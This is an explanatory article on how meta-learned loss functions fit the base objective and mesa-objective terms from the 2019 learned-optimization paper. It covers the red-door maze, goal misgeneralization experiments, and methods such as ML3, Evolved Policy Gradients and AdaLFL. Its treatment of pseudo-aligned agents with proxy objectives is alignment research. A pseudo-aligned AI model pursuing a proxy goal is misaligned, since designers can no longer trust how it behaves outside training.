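# Where meta-learned losses fit among base objectives and mesa-objectives

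## What are a base objective, a mesa-objective and a meta-objective?

A base objective is the criterion a training process uses to select among possible models. If a trained model itself works by search, its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to select among its possible outputs. A meta-objective is the criterion a higher-level process uses to judge and adjust how models are trained. The terms come from two literatures. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) contrasts the mesa-objective with the base objective to discuss the safety of advanced AI. The meta-objective belongs to meta-learning, the branch of machine learning in which one algorithm improves another learning algorithm. Some meta-learning systems learn the loss function that trains a model. Both sets of terms apply to these systems, but the two literatures use the word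 "base" differently.

### Losses, gradient descent and policies

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, for which the usual symbol is $\theta$. A loss is a formula that turns the network's outputs into a single number, lower for better outputs. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and then moves all of them a short way in the direction that lowers it:

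$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. If a model has a single parameter that starts at $\theta = 0$, and the loss is $(\theta - 3)^2$, the gradient is −6. A step with $\alpha = 0.1$ moves $\theta$ to 0.6, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

A policy is a trained model that maps observations to actions or outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts in an environment, a reward function scores what happens, and training raises the expected return, where the return is the total reward over an episode. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents that earn +1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other move. A route of five moves therefore returns 0.6 and a route of ten moves 0.1, while an agent that wanders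 until the 200-step limit ends on −20. These returns rank routes but don't identify whether the goal object's colour or its shape earned the point.

### The definitions of 2019

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it was. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches over parameters, and a route planner is one too. An image classifier generally is not, no matter how low its error is.

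A base optimizer is an optimizer that searches through algorithms. In ordinary training, it is gradient descent or something like it. It selects algorithms according to the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The learned algorithm it finds is often a bundle of heuristics that does no search. If the learned algorithm is itself an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose between outputs is its mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

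Programmers specify the base objective, but they do not specify the mesa-objective. It is whatever criterion the base optimizer happened to find that led to good performance in training. On the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer computes the best policy for its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues put the relationship in two lines:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

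The base objective $O_{\text{base}}$ takes only the policy $\pi_\theta$ as input. The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects the outcome of training only through the behavior it produces, so the base objective gives the same score to two mesa-objectives that produce the same behavior in training.

The behavioral objective is what a system appears to optimize. Formally, it is the objective we would recover with perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behavior. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, but a bottle cap's is just "behave like a bottle cap", which isn't useful. A mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective determines its behavioral objective, because the base objective plays no part in computing outputs after training.

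Hubinger defines optimizers by their internals, even though behavior is much easier to see, because a model that searches and a model made of heuristics can act identically on all the training data and then generalize very differently. He gave this reason in February 2021 to Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP. The 2019 paper acknowledges that it is difficult to check whether any given network is a mesa-optimizer, because there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer and neural networks are hard to interpret.

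### The maze with red doors

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy case. An agent trains on mazes in which all the doors happen to be red. The base objective is 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. On these mazes it is equivalent to another function, 1 if the agent reaches something red and 0 otherwise. Now put the trained agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may head reliably for the blue door, in which case the agent is robustly aligned: its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions. It may equally head for the red objects, with all its skill at mazes intact. That agent is pseudo-aligned, since its objective agreed with the base objective on past data only. (It may also simply fail to cope with the new maze, which would be a loss of capability and would reveal little about its objective.)

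The toy case has since had real counterparts. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in its way, so it mostly followed colour rather than shape. Other agents have leaned towards shape. Brown and Young trained 108 agents on coloured shapes, without distracting objects, and tested each on 276 pairings of objects. In these agents, shape tended to influence the choice more strongly than colour. When a reward fits both features equally well, other factors, such as the network's architecture and the order of its training, determine which feature the agent follows.

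Inferring an aim from behavior also takes care. In a follow-up on the yellow line, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent on its way to the line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so reaching an object is weak evidence that the agent sought it. Brown and Young addressed this by testing whether choices were consistent. They gave each object a single score per agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairings. This is decent evidence of a stable behavioral objective, but it doesn't show whether the network contains a search with an objective inside it, which the term mesa-objective requires.

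### Outer and inner alignment

The 2019 paper splits the problem of getting a system to do what its designers want into two parts. The outer alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal, a gap between the system and the people outside it. The inner alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, a gap within the machine learning system.

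In the maze, if the programmers wanted the agent to reach doors, outer alignment holds, and an agent that searches for red things fails on inner alignment. If they wanted the agent to leave the building, but it is also rewarded for reaching cupboard doors, outer alignment fails, and even an agent that adopts the reward perfectly will treat a cupboard door as being as good as an exit.

Inner alignment in this sense applies only to mesa-optimizers. Hubinger kept that restriction when restating the definitions in *clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), where "objective robustness" covers any agent whose apparent objective departs from the base objective, whether or not it searches. Usage has since loosened. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) describes outer alignment as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as ensuring that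 models do not generalize in misaligned ways.

### The outer loop and the meta-objective

Meta-learning adds a second training process above the first. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) explains that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm such as Q-learning learns a policy, while meta-reinforcement learning aims to learn the reinforcement learning algorithm itself, or parts of it, which then learns a policy. The inner loop is the process that trains the policy. The outer loop adjusts how the inner loop trains, based on the policies it produces. The two loops usually cover different things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an inner loop that works through the examples of one task and an outer loop that works across a set of tasks.

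The numbers that the outer loop adjusts are the meta-parameters, $\phi$. They can be learning rates or the network's starting parameters, and they can also be the weights of a formula that computes the loss. In that last case the inner loop descends a learned loss, $L_\phi$. The outer loop has its own criterion, the meta-objective $J$, by which it scores the trained policy. With $J$ as a score to maximize, the arrangement is:

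$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \; J\big(\theta_K(\phi)\big)$$

where $\theta_K(\phi)$ stands for the policy's parameters after $K$ steps of gradient descent on $L_\phi$. Mathematicians know such nested problems as bilevel optimization. The version closest to the present subject is the one that *From Data to Rewards* (2025) describes as bilevel reinforcement learning, in which an outer objective tunes the parameters of a reward function while an inner loop learns a policy under that reward.

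$J$ and $L_\phi$ need not be the same function, and there is a practical reason for them to differ. *Optimization Encoders* (2026) points out, for a related class of systems, that the inner objective must be computable from the observations available at test time, whereas the outer objective may use supervision that exists only during meta-training.

The last object is the policy objective, $G$, which is the objective the trained policy pursues, if it pursues any. If the policy is an optimizer, $G$ is its mesa-objective.

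A small invented system shows all of them at once. Let the programmers want an agent that finds doors. Their meta-objective $J$ is the share of 100 fresh mazes in which a trained policy ends up at a door. The learned loss has two meta-parameters:

$$L_\phi(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_1 \cdot \text{door} + \phi_2 \cdot \text{red}\big]$$

The term "door" is 1 if a route ends at a door, the term "red" is 1 if it ends at something red, and the average is over the routes the policy takes. The outer loop tries different values of $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, trains a policy with each pair, and keeps the pair whose policy does best on $J$. In all the mazes it uses, including those used to compute $J$, every corridor ends in a red door and nothing else is red. The values (0.2, 0.8) therefore work as well as (1, 0), because a route to a red door has a loss of −1 under either. Suppose the outer loop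 settles on (0.2, 0.8). Suppose also that the policy has become a planner that scores the squares it can reach and walks to the best one, and that its score $G$ is 1 at the end of a corridor and 0 elsewhere.

| Where the route ends | Counts toward $J$ | Value under the learned loss (sign reversed) | Value under $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door at the end of a corridor (every training maze) | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
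| Blue door halfway along | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Red lamp halfway along | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bare end of a corridor | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Training includes only the top row, where all three objectives agree. In a new maze that offers the other three options, $J$ ranks the blue door first, the learned loss $L_\phi$ favors the lamp, and the agent walks to the bare end of the corridor. The three objectives are also stored in different places. $J$ is a line of code that a person wrote. $L_\phi$ is a formula whose two weights the outer loop chose, and anyone can print those weights. $G$ is somewhere in $\theta$, and finding it in a network of realistic size would take a research project.

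### Two meanings of "base"

In meta-learning, "base" means the bottom level. The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) equates the inner algorithm with the "lower" or "base" one and the outer with the "upper" or "meta" one, and *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) also uses "inner-loop" and "base" as synonyms. In *Making Scalable Meta Learning Practical*, Choe, Mehta and colleagues (2023) write $L_{\text{base}}$ for the loss that trains the model and $L_{\text{meta}}$ for the loss that evaluates the result. In one example, classification from imbalanced data, the base loss is a weighted loss over all the training examples, the meta loss is computed on a small set with balanced classes, and the outer level learns the weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* still uses the word this way, with "base-learning tasks" and "base-parameters" at the inner level.

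For Hubinger and colleagues, the base optimizer is whichever optimizer searches over learned algorithms, regardless of its level in the stack. With a single training loop, this usage and the meta-learning one both make gradient descent the base optimizer and its loss the base objective. With a second loop, the two usages can differ. In the maze system, a meta-learning researcher would call $L_\phi$ the base loss, but a reader of the 2019 paper might notice that the outer loop also searches, over ways to train a policy, and wonder whether $J$ should be called the base objective instead. The words "inner" and "outer" only partly resolve the ambiguity, since inner alignment does not mean the alignment of the inner loop.

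The prefixes meta and mesa also depend on a starting point. The 2019 paper starts from the base optimizer and places meta-optimization one layer above it and mesa-optimization one layer below. The prefixes are modeled on the Greek words for "above" and "below", though the Greek is shaky. On AXRP, Hubinger explained mesa-optimization by moving the starting point. Ordinarily, one builds a meta-optimizer by putting a new optimizer on top of gradient descent. But if the network that gradient descent is training develops its own optimization procedure, gradient descent "becomes a meta optimizer", even though no one added a level above it.

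This doesn't quite fit the 2019 glossary, which defines a meta-optimizer as a system *tasked* with producing a base optimizer, since nobody gave gradient descent that task. The glossary bases the label on what a system is for, while the 2021 remark considers only what lies beneath it. The 2019 paper does allow one component to have two labels. In its discussion of AI services that build other services, a service in the middle of the chain can be a meta-optimizer with respect to the service below it and a mesa-optimizer with respect to the service above.

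## How is a loss function learned, and why does it differ from the goal it serves?

An outer loop scores a candidate loss only by how well the policy trained on it does on the meta-objective $J$. Resemblance to $J$ doesn't affect the score, so a loss that looks nothing like $J$ can be selected if it trains good policies. In the maze system with the red doors, the two differed because the training mazes could not separate "door" from "red". They can also differ without such ambiguity, because a learned loss only has to produce a good policy from the usual starting point within the given number of training steps.

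### The two-level problem

The inner loop takes $K$ steps on the learned loss:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\phi(\theta_k), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

From here on, $J$ is a cost, and the outer loop searches for the meta-parameters $\phi$ that give the lowest $J(\theta_K)$. A score, such as the number of mazes solved, can be negated to make it a cost.

The goal $J$ often can't serve as a training loss. It may need information that exists only during meta-training, or it may be a score, such as the share of mazes solved, that changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Even when $J$ has a useful gradient, descending it can be slow or end in a poor local minimum, so training on another function can get the policy to a low $J$ sooner.

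To improve $\phi$ by gradient descent, the outer loop needs to know how $J$ would change if $\phi$ moved a little. Take a single inner step, $\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\phi(\theta_0)$. The starting point $\theta_0$ does not depend on $\phi$, and $J$ depends on $\phi$ only through $\theta_1$. The chain rule then gives the meta-gradient:

$$\nabla_\phi J(\theta_1) = \left(\frac{\partial \theta_1}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta J(\theta_1) = -\alpha \left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \phi} \nabla_\theta L_\phi(\theta_0)\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta J(\theta_1)$$

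The last factor is the slope of $J$ at the new parameters. The factor before it is a mixed second derivative, which measures how the inner gradient would change if $\phi$ changed. The formula uses only the learned loss's slope at $\theta_0$, not its value or the location of its minimum.

A one-parameter example shows how a learned loss can move away from the goal it serves. Let the goal be $J = (\theta-1)^2$ and the learned loss be $L_\phi = (\theta-\phi)^2$, with $\theta_0 = 0$ and step size $\alpha = 0.1$. The inner gradient is $2(\theta-\phi)$, so $\partial\theta_1/\partial\phi = 0.2$. If $\phi$ starts at 1, the learned loss and $J$ are the same function. One step takes $\theta$ to 0.2, where the slope of $J$ is −1.6, so the meta-gradient is $0.2 \times (-1.6) = -0.32$. The outer loop therefore raises $\phi$, which moves the learned loss away from $J$. It continues until $\phi = 5$, where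 a single step takes $\theta$ exactly to 1, the minimum of $J$.

With more inner steps, the effect of $\phi$ accumulates:

$$\frac{\partial \theta_{k+1}}{\partial \phi} = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2_\theta L_\phi(\theta_k)\big)\frac{\partial \theta_k}{\partial \phi} - \alpha \frac{\partial}{\partial \phi}\nabla_\theta L_\phi(\theta_k)$$

The first term carries forward the effect of $\phi$ on earlier steps, and the second adds its effect on the current one. *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (Grefenstette, Amos and colleagues, 2019) shows that this calculation is possible when $J$ and each step of the inner optimizer are differentiable, and the inner gradient is a differentiable function of $\phi$. If $J$ is not differentiable, as with the machine translation score BLEU, the paper suggests using a differentiable stand-in or a statistical estimate of the gradient. The calculation also requires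 keeping the intermediate parameters and gradients of all $K$ steps in memory, which in practice keeps $K$ small.

### Differentiating through training

*Meta Learning via Learned Loss* (Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) introduced ML3, a method built on the meta-gradient. The loss is a neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units. In supervised tasks, it takes the correct answer and the model's prediction as inputs, as squared error does. In reinforcement learning from direct experience, it takes the states, actions, goal and the probabilities that the policy gave to those actions.

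Meta-training starts with random loss parameters $\phi$ and random model parameters $\theta$. The model takes one gradient step on the learned loss. The updated model is then evaluated on an ordinary task loss, $J$, and $\phi$ takes one step down the meta-gradient. After a set number of steps, $\theta$ is reset to random values. Bechtle and colleagues found that updating $\phi$ after every inner step worked better than backpropagating through a longer chain of steps. After meta-training, $\phi$ stays fixed, and new models train on the learned loss alone.

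On sine curves and on pairs of handwritten digits, models trained this way did better on new tasks than models trained directly on the task loss. Both used the same learning rate, but steeper slopes in the loss produce larger steps, so part of this advantage may just come from a better step size. The control experiments used a stronger baseline, PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used hand-designed reinforcement learning algorithm. On a simulated reaching arm and a four-legged "ant", ML3 needed on average a fifth as many samples as PPO to reach 80% of task performance.

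In other experiments, Bechtle and colleagues made $J$ and the learned loss differ on purpose. In one, the task was to recover the frequency of a sine wave from data. Squared error has many local minima here, and gradient descent tends to get stuck in one. During meta-training, $J$ was the squared distance to the true frequency, while the learned loss still received only the target and predicted values of the wave. The learned loss then had a single bowl around the true frequency. In another experiment, an underpowered car could not drive straight up a hill, so moving greedily toward the goal often failed. During meta-training, $J$ included intermediate goal positions that were unavailable later. The loss learned with these hints brought the car to the top in a few updates, but the loss learned without them did not. Hints also helped in a robot-modeling task, where the loss learned without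 them did worse than squared error on one of two arms.

The one-step meta-gradient is still used, often to learn a few coefficients instead of a whole network. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record and can't try new actions, a common loss combines a term favoring actions that a value estimate rates highly with a term favoring actions in the record. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) learns the balance between the two during training. It also splits the policy into one that acts and one that supplies targets for the value estimate. The average score over fifteen tasks rose from 61.2 to 83.0. Changing only the outer criterion for the acting policy reduced the average to 78.8 with one alternative and 79.4 with another. All three criteria were proxies for the actual return, because the agent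 could not measure it by acting.

### Evolving a loss

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, wanted $J$ to be the return at the end of a long training run. No explicit formula connects that return to $\phi$, so they used evolution strategies, which need only a score. The outer loop adds random noise to $\phi$, trains a policy from scratch with each noisy version of the loss, and moves $\phi$ toward the noise that led to higher returns:

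$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \frac{\delta}{V\sigma} \sum_{v=1}^{V} F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon_v)\,\epsilon_v$$

Here $\epsilon_v$ is a random vector, $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, $\delta$ is the outer step size, and $F$ is the average final return of the policies trained with that version. Each of the 5,000 rounds used 64 noise vectors and 256 policies, for a total of 1.28 million training runs. Houthooft and colleagues mixed in a standard hand-written loss to get the search started and faded it out over the first 500 rounds.

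The loss network takes as input the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps of experience: states, actions, the ends of episodes and the policy's action probabilities. In most tasks its input does not include reward, which affects the network only through $J$ during meta-training. The input does include reward when the agent could not otherwise know what to do, as in a task where a one-legged hopper is rewarded for hopping forward in some environments and backward in others.

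Agents trained with the learned loss learned faster than PPO agents and ended with higher returns on randomized versions of several simulated robots, mostly without access to the rewards that PPO used. The gradients of the learned loss and of PPO's objective had a rank correlation of only about 0.5, so the learned loss often pushed the policy in a different direction, yet the policy still earned more reward. With the hopper, some of the difference came from exploration. Agents trained with the learned loss tried both directions before settling on the right one, even though this visibly lowered their returns at first, while most PPO agents stalled.

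It is less clear how well such a loss works on new problems. Houthooft and colleagues meta-trained a loss only on ants with targets to their right, and it could still train an ant to walk left. They called this generalization "rudimentary". Two other methods, one that learned a policy and one that learned a policy's starting parameters, produced ants that kept walking right. In *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) groups this work with methods that transfer to similar environments but only to a limited extent to very different ones. Kirsch's own successor to it, MetaGenRL, uses gradients to learn a loss intended to work across a range of robots.

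### Letting a language model write the loss

In the newest approach, a language model writes the loss as a short program. The model is given the scores of earlier candidates and proposes a new loss, which is then scored in a training run. The meta-parameters are the program's text, and there is no meta-gradient.

| | Differentiating through training | Evolution | Language-model proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
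| Form of the loss | Usually a network, or a formula with coefficients | Usually a network | Code |
| What $J$ has to supply | A gradient, or an estimate of one | A score | A score |
| Typical inner run | A few steps | A partial or whole run | A whole run |
| Candidates | One, adjusted step by step | Often thousands or more | Tens |
| Readable by a person | Only if it is a formula | Rarely | Usually |

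*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2025) compared such methods on several parts of reinforcement learning. The part closest to a learned loss is Learned Policy Optimisation, which replaces the term in PPO's objective that discourages large changes to the policy. All its inputs derive from two quantities: how much more likely the new policy makes an action than the old policy did, and how much better than expected the action turned out. One version was an evolved neural network. Another came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which started from PPO's formula and proposed variations.

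The evolved network did better in the environments used for meta-training, and the language model's formulas did best in unfamiliar ones. Goldie and colleagues suggest that the formulas transferred well because they were all close to PPO, which already works across a broad range of environments. The formulas' hyperparameters were also tuned separately for each environment, which gave them a little extra information about the test. When the learned component had many inputs, as in an elaborate learned optimizer, the language model mostly failed to use them, leaving evolution as practically the only option. Goldie and colleagues recommend language models when there are few inputs and a good formula to start from. They also found that copying an evolved network into a fresh network of the same size sometimes improved transfer and required no new experience.

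These rankings are tentative. Meta-learning takes so much compute that the study did only one meta-training run per method, and o3-mini is far behind current models, so the failure with many inputs may not last. The trouble with transfer has persisted, though. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generator of problems for agents that write losses, optimizers and other components. In one problem, the agent develops a loss and a network for two known environments, and both are then tested on two environments the agent has never seen. Most earlier benchmarks had scored an algorithm on the same problems the agent used to develop it. Algorithms often did worse on the generator's hidden test problems than on the ones used for development. The generator also lets $J$ be either final performance or the energy or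 time a model takes to reach a set fraction of a baseline's score.

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of search to the algorithms that train language models. It started from GRPO, a common method for training models on problems with checkable answers, and used Gemini 3 Pro to propose 63 variants. Each variant trained a small mathematics model for eight passes over 5,000 problems. The best variant raised a weighted average over six benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5. The same average guided the search, and the best of 63 attempts on any noisy score will look somewhat better than it is. Most of the gain came from AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. The model trained with the best variant solved 13 of them at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 8 under GRPO. On two other benchmarks, the best variant scored slightly below GRPO.

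### A minimum in the wrong place

The one-parameter problem shows what a limited number of steps does to a learned loss. Keep $J = (\theta-1)^2$, $L_\phi = (\theta-\phi)^2$, $\theta_0 = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, but allow $K = 3$ steps. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to $\phi$, so

$$\theta_K = \phi\,(1 - 0.8^K)$$

Three steps close 48.8% of the distance to the target, so for the policy to reach 1, the target must be $\phi^* = 1/(1-0.8^3) \approx 2.05$. The table compares training on this loss with training on $J$.

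| Steps | $\theta$, trained on $J$ | $J$ | $\theta$, trained on the learned loss | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 1.51 | 0.26 |
| 17 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| Convergence | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.05 | 1.10 |

After three steps, training on the learned loss minimizes $J$ perfectly, while training on $J$ itself works poorly. With more training, $J$ becomes the better loss. By the seventeenth step, the policy trained on the learned loss is worse than it was before any training, and at convergence its $J$ is 1.10. The learned loss keeps falling throughout, so someone who watched only that number would think training was going well.

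The outer loop found the exact optimum of its problem, which was to minimize $J$ after three steps from zero. The best loss for that problem has its minimum away from the minimum of $J$. The gap shrinks as the number of steps grows, with the best $\phi$ being 5 for one step, 1.12 for ten and 1.01 for twenty.

The best $\phi$ also depends on where training starts. If a policy starts at $\theta = 2$, as far from the goal as before but on the other side, the loss with $\phi = 2.05$ leaves it almost where it was, while three steps on $J$ would bring it to 1.51. If the outer loop had drawn its starting points equally from 0 and 2, the best $\phi$ would have been exactly 1. Real methods randomize the start, which should remove some errors of this kind. But a randomly initialized neural network is still untrained, so the outer loop gets little evidence about how its loss affects a policy that is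 already good.

### Short-horizon bias in practice

Inner runs are usually kept short to save compute, because an outer loop may need thousands of updates and each one contains an entire inner run. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied a simpler meta-parameter, the learning rate, and found that outer loops with short horizons produce learning rates that are far too small.

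The reason is a conflict between steep and shallow directions. When the loss surface is shaped like a long valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor, the noisy gradients from small batches of data bounce the parameters from wall to wall. A smaller learning rate reduces the bouncing and lowers the loss immediately, but it nearly stops progress along the floor. A $J$ measured after a few steps reflects the immediate drop in loss but not the slower progress. In a simulated problem with 1,000 dimensions, a schedule of learning rates chosen one step at a time ended with a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, while a schedule optimized for all 250 steps reached 4.25. With a small network for handwritten digits, a schedule tuned for 100 steps left the training loss at step 20,000 more than a thousand times higher than a schedule tuned for 20,000 steps did.

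The one-parameter example is related to this effect but is not an instance of it. The bias Wu and colleagues describe requires both noise and a mixture of steep and shallow directions, and the example has neither. Their outer loop also changed only the step size and left the minimum of the loss where it was. If the example's outer loop could change only the scale $c$ in $c(\theta-1)^2$, it would choose $c = 5$, and $\theta$ would reach 1 in one step and stay there. This agrees with their proof that in one dimension the short-sighted choice of learning rate is also the best one for the long run. In both cases, $J$ depends only on the state of the policy at step $K$. Whether the resulting error is an overcautious step or a misplaced minimum depends on which features of training the outer loop can change. There is no bias to correct when the real training run is as short as the one used in meta-training,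 as it is when a model must adapt from a few examples.

Learned losses have shown the problem too. Houthooft and colleagues evolved a loss on runs of 128 policy updates, then used it to train for 1,536. The return declined soon after update 128 and then crashed. This resembles the pattern in the table above and could be due to a misplaced minimum, but the loss network may also have been given kinds of experience on which it had never been tuned. They repeated the meta-training with inner runs that started from policies saved in earlier rounds, so the loss had to be useful to partly trained policies as well. Policies trained with the new loss continued to learn past the old limit, which is consistent with either explanation.

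### Losses that change during training

Another response is to let the loss change during a run. Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions*, first learn a loss with ML3 and then keep adjusting it while the model trains. After each model update on the learned loss, they move $\phi$ one step down the one-step meta-gradient, and they never reset the model to its starting point. In the one-parameter problem, an outer loop that solved each step exactly would choose $\phi = 5$ for the first step and $\phi = 1$ after that.

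They compared this method, AdaLFL, with the usual hand-written losses, a fixed ML3 loss, and a method that adapts only the learning rate. The results below are average test errors over ten runs. Housing is a regression task with a small network, and the other two tasks are image classification.

| Task | Hand-written loss | Fixed ML3 loss | AdaLFL | Adaptive learning rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
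| California housing (squared error) | 0.0157 | 0.0276 | 0.0151 | 0.0154 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C network | 10.3% | 10.2% | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN 28-10 network | 30.5% | 31.1% | 26.7% | 22.9% |

On the housing data, the fixed learned loss did much worse than ordinary squared error, as might be expected of a loss built for the start of training. To test whether a longer horizon would help, Raymond and colleagues extended ML3's inner run on the CIFAR-10 network from one step to twenty, about the limit of a consumer graphics card's memory. The error fell only from 10.2% to 9.7%, but twenty steps is still a tiny part of a training run of around 100,000 steps.

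The last column is a reason to be cautious about what the adaptive loss contributes. On three of the twelve combinations of task and network, including both image tasks in the table, adjusting a single number beat adjusting a whole loss. Doubling a loss has the same effect on gradient descent as doubling the learning rate, so every learned loss also tunes the step size. Raymond and colleagues suspect that the fixed learning rates they took from earlier work were poor for these three cases. AdaLFL did better on the other nine, so the shape of the loss seems to matter as well as its scale. However, training with AdaLFL on CIFAR-100 took about 50 hours instead of 9.

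AdaLFL also still uses a horizon of only one step. When Wu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate during training with a five-step horizon, the rate quickly shrank until progress was very slow. In AdaLFL, the learned loss often flattens once the model has converged, which shrinks the steps in the same way. Raymond and colleagues interpret this as a useful form of early stopping, but warn that it can end training too soon.

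These losses have very different shapes from the cross-entropy loss that served as $J$ for the image tasks. Cross-entropy always falls as the model gives more probability to the correct class, but many of the learned losses rise again as that probability approaches 1, so they penalize the model for being very sure of a right answer. Raymond and colleagues compare this to label smoothing, a technique that discourages overconfidence and often improves results on new images. The same losses penalize bad mistakes severely early in training and only mildly later, which makes the model less sensitive to outliers.

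## Is a learned loss a base objective or a mesa-objective?

A learned loss works like a base objective, since the inner loop uses it to select among policies, but like a mesa-objective, it was found by another search process rather than written by a programmer. With a single training loop, the case Hubinger and colleagues mainly had in mind, these two properties don't conflict. A second loop brings them into conflict, and the label then depends on which loop one treats as the base optimizer.

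### The definitions, clause by clause

A base objective has to select among possible models. A learned loss does this at every inner step, so it meets the clause easily.

An objective is a mesa-objective only if a model uses it to select among its own outputs. A policy's outputs are its actions, and the policy does not use the learned loss to choose them. In the maze system with the red doors, the trained planner chose squares by its own score, $G$, so deleting both weights of the learned loss after training would not have changed the agent's routes.

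However, programmers write base objectives but not mesa-objectives, which suggests that a learned loss is a mesa-objective. In the maze system, for example, nobody picked the weights (0.2, 0.8). The outer loop kept them because policies trained with them reached doors.

People write more of some learned losses than of others, though. In the offline method of Cho, Choi and Hong, people wrote both terms of the loss, and the outer loop set only the balance between them. In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, people chose little more than the network's inputs and size. The amount of control people have over a learned loss also varies. Hubinger and colleagues write that practitioners have direct control over the base objective. Anyone running an inner loop has some control of this kind, since they can overwrite $\phi$ before training starts. In the maze system, they could change (0.2, 0.8) to (1, 0) in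 a few seconds. They could also change any weight in a loss network like ML3's, but they would rarely know which change to make.

The table sorts objectives by what they select and by who produced them.

| | People wrote it | A search process found it |
|---|---|---|
| Selects among policies | An ordinary loss (base objective) | A learned loss |
| Selects among a policy's outputs | The goal of a hand-coded route planner | A mesa-objective |

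The 2019 terms "base objective" and "mesa-objective" cover the top left and bottom right cells, the two that occur when one training loop produces one model. A learned loss shares a row with one of these cells and a column with the other.

### Three ways to assign the words

Suppose the inner loop is the base optimizer. The learned loss is then the base objective, the policy is the learned algorithm, and $G$ is the mesa-objective if the policy is an optimizer. The outer loop plays the role of engineers tuning the loss by hand. This reading suits questions about a particular policy, such as what pressures shaped it. It also allows direct comparison with ordinary training, because gradients update the policy's parameters in the same way whether a person or a program produced the loss.

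Now suppose the outer loop is the base optimizer. $J$ is then the base objective, and the outer loop searches over whole learners, each made up of gradient descent, a starting point and a loss to descend. Such a learner is itself an optimizer. Its outputs are trained policies, and it selects among them by $L_\phi$, so $L_\phi$ is the learner's mesa-objective. The equations have the same form as well. With costs in place of scores, the pair that Hubinger and colleagues wrote for base and mesa-objectives becomes

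$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; J(\pi_\phi), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\phi = \arg\min_\pi \; L_\phi(\pi)$$

This is the two-level problem of learning a loss, except that in practice the inner loop stops after $K$ steps, usually well before reaching the minimum.

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-objective" even when people write the search procedure. In what they call hard-coded optimization, the learned algorithm provides only the objective function, and the programmers provide the search. They suggest this as a possible safety measure because it might let people specify or train the mesa-objective directly. Their usage weakens the objection that a learned loss is not a mesa-objective because a person wrote gradient descent and the outer loop found only an objective. A more serious objection is that they distinguish meta-optimization from mesa-optimization, a distinction that matters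 most for learned optimizers.

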